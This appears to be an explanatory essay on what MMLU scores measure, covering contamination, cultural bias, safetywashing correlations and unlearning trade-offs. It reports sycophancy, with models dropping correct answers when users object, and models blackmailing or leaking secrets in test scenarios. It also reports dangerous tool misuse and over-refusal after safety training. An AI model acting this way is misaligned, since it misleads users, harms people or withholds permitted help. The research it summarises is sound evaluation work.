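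Because the questions came from the public web, models might have seen them already. Zhao and colleagues therefore reworded each question, shuffled its options and, half the time, replaced a randomly chosen option with "None of the other choices". This became the right answer if it replaced the correct option.

MMLU-CF published 10,000 questions and kept another 10,000 secret. At first, models scored almost the same on both halves, with 96% of the gaps below one point. If a model later does much better on the public half, it has probably trained on those questions. Keeping questions secret protects the test from leaks, but benchmarks with private questions don't seem to saturate more slowly than public ones.

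GPT-4o scored 88.0% on MMLU and 73.4% on MMLU-CF. It is tempting to put the whole drop of 14.6 points down to contamination, but Zhao and colleagues also report scores from before they changed the questions:

| Questions | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 88.0% | 71.4% | 68.1% |
| New questions, unchanged | 79.8% | 65.3% | 63.8% |
| Reworded | 78.6% | 63.1% | 62.3% |
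| Reworded and shuffled | 77.9% | 62.8% | 61.8% |
| All three changes | 73.4% | 58.2% | 57.1% |

More than half of GPT-4o's drop, 8.2 points, comes from moving to the new questions. Zhao and colleagues chose harder ones because GPT-4o had rated nearly a third of MMLU below level 4, and the mix of subjects also changed. Another 4.5 points come from adding "None of the other choices", which makes a question harder even for someone who has never seen it. Rewording and shuffling should leave the difficulty about the same, and they lowered GPT-4o's score by only 1.9 points. But that drop is a sign of how well GPT-4o remembered the websites the new questions came from, not how well it remembered MMLU.

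The 14.6-point drop is therefore compatible with a lot of contamination in MMLU or with hardly any. To tell which, Zhao and colleagues would have needed new questions exactly as hard as the old ones.

Comparing two models on the same questions avoids part of this problem. Llama 3.3 70B scored 4.3 points higher than the older Llama 3 70B on MMLU, but 0.1 points lower on MMLU-CF. The newer model's training data may have included more of MMLU. The difference could also be an artefact, because the MMLU scores in this comparison don't all come from the same test method, and changing the method alone can move a score by several points.

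Rewording MMLU's own questions is a fairer way to test whether models have memorised them. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tested six models on 100 questions and found that scores fell by an average of 7.0 points when the questions referred to things indirectly instead of by name. In law and ethics, scores fell by 19.8 points. Memorisation may explain some of the drop, but indirect questions also take an extra step to understand.

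The same study searched for copies of 513 MMLU questions, nine per subject, and judged 13.8% to be contaminated. It estimated that contamination raised accuracy by 3.0 to 5.4 points, depending on the field. The overall rate has a sampling error of about three points either way, but the rates for single subjects are very rough. Philosophy had the highest rate, 66.7%, but that is six questions out of nine, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 30% to 93%.

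The study's hidden-option test flagged an average of 72.5% of the same 513 questions, five times the rate from the search. The two methods therefore can't be measuring the same thing. The hidden-option figure includes partial matches, which are easier to produce by guessing. DeepSeek-R1 partly reconstructed 76.6% of the hidden options but reproduced none exactly. The search can instead miss leaked questions that someone has paraphrased.

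### One country's exams

Many MMLU questions are also hard to use outside the United States. Gema and colleagues found that the law and accounting questions depend on American rules without saying so, and that a virology question refers to "the Latino population" without naming a country. An excellent lawyer in Nairobi could fail the professional law questions because they test American law.

For *Global MMLU* (2024), Shivalika Singh and colleagues had annotators label 50 questions from each MMLU subject according to whether answering them required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. About 28% did. Of the questions that required geographical knowledge, 84.9% were about North America or Europe. As in MMLU-Redux, the sample gave small subjects as much weight as large ones, so the share of culturally specific questions in the full test may differ somewhat.

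Singh and colleagues also released the test in 42 languages, using a mixture of human and machine translation. Model rankings changed more on the culturally dependent questions than on the others. The number of questions about American life in the test could therefore affect which model a developer chooses for Indonesian users.

OpenAI's MMMLU, a version of MMLU translated by professionals, has the same limitation, because a question about American contract law is still about American law when it is asked in Swahili. Translation also keeps every wrong answer in the answer key and can add new errors.

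Other researchers have started from local exams instead. CMMLU (Haonan Li and colleagues, 2023) has 11,528 questions in Chinese, some of them on China's driving rules and food culture. KMMLU (Guijin Son and colleagues, 2024) has 35,030 questions from Korean exams, and ArabicMMLU (Fajri Koto and colleagues, 2024) has 14,575 questions, mostly from school exams in Arabic-speaking countries. These tests are much better evidence of whether a model knows what people in those places study.

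Tests written separately in each language, such as ArabicMMLU and the Korean KMMLU, are worse than translated tests for measuring what a model loses when only the language changes, because their content changes too. GPT-4 scored 72.5% on ArabicMMLU and just under 60% on KMMLU, compared with 86.4% on the English MMLU, but this doesn't show that its Korean was worse than its Arabic, since the questions differ in difficulty and subject. The same problem makes the drop on MMLU-CF hard to interpret.

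That loss is now small in widely used languages. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) tested twelve specialised decision models on matching questions in English and 13 other languages. Compared with English, the models lost 0.6 to 2.5 points in French, 0.3 to 2.7 in Malay and 4.3 to 8.1 in Swahili. The Malay result shows that models can handle a language well even if it isn't one of the most common online. The figures are only a rough guide to how the leading models would do on MMMLU, because the models tested weren't general chatbots.

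An average across languages can also hide a serious weakness. One of the twelve models, Jeffan-27B-1211, lost 15.0 points in Tamil, where no other model lost more than 5.2. Its average loss across all 13 languages was 3.5 points, within the range of the other models.

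## What does an MMLU score tell safety researchers?

AI safety researchers use MMLU mainly as a measure of general ability. They compare MMLU scores with safety test results to see whether the safety tests measure anything besides ability. They also run MMLU before and after changing a model to see how much the change reduced its ability. Both uses assume that an average over 57 subjects measures a single general ability.

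### Does the average measure one ability?

Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, checked this assumption with item response theory, a statistical method exam designers use to work out how hard each question is. They analyzed the answers of 1,000 open-weight models (which anyone can download) to all 14,042 questions, about 14 million answers in total.

The method gives each model an ability, θ, and each question a difficulty, b. Each question also has a discrimination, a, which is how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. The chance of a correct answer is then:

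- P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. If its ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73% when a is 1 and 88% when a is 2.

In this version, each model has a single ability. Paquin and Jain compared it with a version that gives each model two abilities, one for the 3,153 questions in STEM subjects and one for the other 10,889. The estimated correlation between the two abilities was 0.965; it would be 1 if MMLU measured only one ability. The two-ability version predicted held-out answers better than the one-ability version, so the difference between the abilities is probably real. But the improvement multiplied the typical probability assigned to a model's actual result by only about 1.0003.

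Paquin and Jain conclude that the average MMLU score mostly reflects factual recall rather than reasoning. They expect recall to matter more outside STEM, and about 78% of the questions are on non-STEM subjects. Their conclusion fits the evidence from MMLU-Pro that writing out reasoning barely helps on MMLU. However, a question's subject is only a rough guide to the kind of thinking it needs. As they acknowledge, college biology counts as STEM even though it is full of facts to remember, while formal logic, which requires reasoning, doesn't.

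They also tried to predict difficulty from nine features of a question's wording, such as how many steps of reasoning it seems to need. Together these explained only 3.6% of the variation in difficulty. After the strictest corrections, the density of names was the only feature whose effect clearly differed between the two halves of the test. Questions dense with names were harder in STEM, but not elsewhere.

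A developer who wants the 50 best models at STEM and picks the top 50 by overall MMLU score would get 11 models (22%) that aren't in the STEM top 50. But a ranking based on fewer questions is noisier, whatever the questions are about. When Paquin and Jain ranked models on the same number of randomly drawn questions, 14.4% of the overall top 50 missed the new top 50. When they drew 19 whole subjects at random, as many as STEM contains, the figure was 22.4%. The STEM ranking therefore differs from the overall ranking about as much as a ranking on 19 random subjects does. The mismatch still matters to the developer, but it isn't evidence that reasoning is a separate ability, and Paquin and Jain don't treat it as such.

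The correlation of 0.965 supports using a single number, but it depends on which models are in the sample. These ranged from 3.2 million parameters to over 180 billion. Across a range that wide, strong models beat weak ones at almost everything, so scores on almost any two tests will correlate. The sample included no closed models and none of today's leading ones, whose MMLU scores are only a few points apart. The two abilities could be much less correlated among those leading models. The models with unusually strong STEM results, such as Qwen2-72B, were tuned for reasoning, and developers now train most leading models to reason.

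### Are safety tests just capability tests?

If one number can summarise ability, researchers can check whether a safety benchmark merely measures the same thing. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) did this for dozens of models in *Safetywashing*. The title is their term for presenting an ordinary gain in ability as progress on safety. For example, if larger models always do better on a test of truthfulness, a company can announce a "safer" model by training a larger one.

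Their method has four steps:

1. Make a table with a row for each model and a column for each capability benchmark. The main analysis used 26 chat models and 12 benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Rescale each column to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. Find the first principal component, which is the set of weights on the 12 benchmarks that spreads the models out the most.
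3. Multiply each model's rescaled results by these weights and add them up. The total is the model's capabilities score.
4. Rank the models by this score and again by a safety benchmark, with the safest first, and compute the correlation between the two rankings. It is 1 if the order is the same and −1 if it is reversed.

The squares of the 12 weights must add up to 1, so if the weights were equal, each would be about 0.29, and a model one standard deviation above average on everything would score about 3.5. The actual scores ranged from −7.56 for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. This single number accounted for 71% of the variation among the chat models.

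To decide what counts as a high correlation, Ren and colleagues looked at the average correlation between the capability benchmarks, which was 0.675. They treated correlations below 0.4 as low.

| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capabilities score |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 0.888 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.822 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.812 |
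| MT-Bench | Giving good answers in conversation | 0.787 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups alike in decisions | 0.332 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.285 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get past safeguards | −0.314 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −0.499 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.668 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −0.875 |

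More capable models were better at recognising moral norms, but also more likely to agree with the user when they shouldn't. Evidently, a model can know what is right without doing it. The WMDP figure is less surprising, because that benchmark rates models as safer when they know less, and more capable models know more biology.

How a test is scored can matter as much as its subject. Ren and colleagues used MMLU answers to measure calibration, or whether a model is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Across models, accuracy had a correlation of 0.955 with the Brier score, which is the average squared error of a model's confidence, but only 0.201 with a direct measure of calibration error. The Brier score tracks accuracy more closely because it also improves when a model knows more of the answers. A model that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated,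 and so is one that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, but the first has a Brier score of 0.09 and the second 0.24, where lower is better.

Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied correlate closely with general ability. They want designers of new safety tests to report this correlation and safety researchers to concentrate on problems that won't go away as models improve.

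A property can track ability and still matter for safety. A model that gives fewer false answers about medicine is safer to use, whatever the reason for the improvement. Ren and colleagues can accept this and still argue that if truthfulness improves with scale anyway, safety researchers are more useful elsewhere. But a correlation shows how the models rank, not how good any of them are. If three models of rising ability give dangerous advice 30%, 25% and 20% of the time, the correlation is perfect and the best model is still dangerous. The correlation also doesn't show whether scale will fix the problem soon enough.

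A benchmark that is useless for comparing different models can still be useful for testing a technique on one model, since the model's size and pretraining stay fixed. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers have agreed to limit benchmarks to uses like this before, and abandoned the limits once a benchmark became popular. Their worry about how people will use a benchmark is reasonable, but it doesn't make a properly controlled experiment less informative.

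Ability also might not be the cause, since the companies that train the largest models may also do the most safety training. But safety training doesn't seem to be the full explanation, because TruthfulQA scores still had a correlation of 0.697 with ability among base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants.

A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, since a benchmark with random scores would also have a correlation near zero. With only 26 models, two unrelated rankings will have a correlation above 0.39 or below −0.39 about one time in 20 by chance, so weaker correlations, such as 0.285 and −0.314, are hard to distinguish from zero.

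### What newer models show

Later studies support checking for a correlation, but they also show how much the result can vary. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four safety benchmarks for agents (models that act by using tools). It measured ability by combining results on 500 MMLU questions with results on GPQA Diamond.

In R-Judge, one of the four benchmarks, a model judges whether the record of an agent's actions is unsafe. The usual R-Judge score correlated at 0.76 with MMLU. The correlation was 0.16 when the team counted only how often models recognised harmless records as harmless. This second correlation was unstable, since it had been 0.85 among the first nine models they tested.

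They also measured how often models avoided blackmail and leaking secrets in fictional scenarios. More capable models tended to do worse, with a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models. After they added newer models, for a total of 40, the correlation was −0.16, but the uncertainty was too large to tell whether the relationship had weakened. Models with similar MMLU and GPQA results often differed in safety, and much of the difference was associated with which company made them.

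*PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models will use dangerous tools, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models and among the most willing to misuse the tools, while Claude 4 Sonnet was also capable but much less willing. The study measured quality by Elo, a system for ranking competitors, rather than by a score built from MMLU, so the result is not an exact replication.

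The negative result for sycophancy has held up better. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,000 MMLU questions that all of them answered correctly. After each correct answer, the user objected, for example with "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake", and the researchers counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer. In many cases larger models switched more often, and Qwen3-32B did so 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Because every model had first answered all the questions correctly, differences in how many they could answer can't explain this.

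There may be no such thing as a "safety score" to set beside the capabilities score. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that capability tests with the same label, such as reasoning, ranked models in similar orders, while safety tests with the same label often didn't. The safety tests aren't necessarily bad, since a word like "fairness" may cover several unrelated kinds of behaviour. But a correlation between ability and one safety test doesn't show that ability correlates with safety in general.

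### What does safety training cost?

The alignment tax is the ability that a model loses through safety training. Researchers often measure it by running MMLU before and after the training. MMLU's saturation matters less here than for ranking models, because a score of 92% can still fall a long way.

The best-known example comes from unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it loses some particular knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) has 3,668 multiple-choice questions in its final version, covering biology, chemistry and computer security. They serve as a proxy for knowledge useful in building weapons or attacking computers. The questions cover topics close to the dangerous material, so that publishing them wouldn't itself help an attacker.

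Their unlearning method, RMU, works on a model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute as it reads a text. The researchers train the model on hazardous papers and computer code and, alongside them, on ordinary text from Wikipedia. On the hazardous text, RMU pushes the activations towards a random direction, which scrambles them. On the ordinary text, it penalises any change:

- Loss = ‖h_new(hazardous) − c·u‖² + α‖h_new(ordinary) − h_old(ordinary)‖²

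Here h_old and h_new are the activations before and after the change, u is the random direction, c sets how hard to push and α sets how much weight to put on preserving everything else. Li and colleagues applied this to biology and computer security in several open models, with these results before and after:

| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 63.7% → 31.2% | 75.3% → 30.7% |
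| WMDP, computer security | 44.0% → 28.2% | 49.7% → 29.0% |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1% → 57.1% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| MMLU, college biology | 68.1% → 63.2% | 88.9% → 84.0% |
| MMLU, virology | 52.4% → 25.9% | 57.2% → 22.3% |
| MMLU, college computer science | 50.0% → 49.0% | 63.0% → 57.0% |
| MMLU, computer security | 65.0% → 45.0% | 84.0% → 46.0% |

Zephyr's score on hazardous knowledge fell close to chance, while its overall MMLU score dropped by only one point. The Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*, a summary for general readers, described MMLU accuracy under an earlier version of the method as "nearly untouched". That is a fair description of the average, but Zephyr's score on MMLU's virology questions fell to chance. An unusually large number of those questions are faulty, but the faults can't explain the fall because they were there before the method was applied as well as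 after.

The average barely moved because each subject is a small part of it. Computer security has 100 questions, so a 20-point loss means 20 fewer correct answers out of 14,042, or 0.14 points overall. If every subject had equal weight, the loss would still be only 0.35 points. Virology's 166 questions account for another 0.31 points of Zephyr's drop. A model could therefore become useless to a hospital or a security team with little change in its average.

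Li and colleagues reported these losses and suggested giving approved users, such as virologists, access to the original model. They also found that further training on texts about hacking restored the lost computer security knowledge. A low WMDP score after RMU is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is permanently gone, at least when anyone can download the model and retrain it.

### Catching what the average misses

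The simplest remedy, which researchers still use, is to report scores on the subjects closest to whatever they tried to change. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) introduces a newer unlearning method and compares it with RMU, checking for damage on MMLU topics close to biosecurity and cybersecurity. The new method removed more hazardous knowledge from two small models than RMU did and left them with slightly higher MMLU accuracy.

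Choosing the subjects in advance helps, because testing all 57 for a significant drop at the usual 5% threshold should produce about three false alarms even if nothing has changed. Li and colleagues also tried unlearning parts of MMLU itself, and their results show why neighbouring subjects need separate figures. When they removed international and professional law from Zephyr, its score on jurisprudence, which they wanted to keep, fell from 71.3% to 37.0%. That accounted for only about a quarter of a point of the 4.1-point drop in the overall score. Most of the drop was probably the intended loss, because professional law is such a large part of the test.

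Breaking the score down by subject doesn't show whether a model can write a sensible reply, so researchers often add MT-Bench, in which another model grades replies in 80 conversations from 1 to 10. LLMU, one of the older unlearning methods that Li and colleagues tested, left Zephyr with 44.7% on MMLU, well above chance, but an MT-Bench score of 1.00, the lowest possible. The model could still choose many correct multiple-choice answers after losing the ability to hold a conversation. RMU lowered the MT-Bench score only from 7.33 to 7.10.

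*SafeTuneBed* (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025) introduced a standard toolkit for evaluating defences meant to keep a model safe when customers fine-tune it on their own data. For each defence, the toolkit measures zero-shot MMLU accuracy, MT-Bench scores and how often the model complies with harmful requests. Of the 24 recent defences that Hossain and colleagues examined, more than 60% had been tested on a combination of datasets that no other defence had used. Without a common procedure, the losses in capability that these defences cause are almost impossible to compare.

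Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests. XSTest and OR-Bench test for this with requests that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. MMLU's original scoring can't detect this problem because it takes an answer from the letter probabilities even if the model would have refused to reply.

Some changes in a model's behavior appear only when a user pushes back on its answers. Blank and colleagues tested OLMo-3-7B, an open model, before and after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies. It abandoned correct answers under pressure 12% of the time before this training and 32% of the time after. An ordinary MMLU run on the same 1,000 questions would not have detected the increase, because the model's first answers were all correct.
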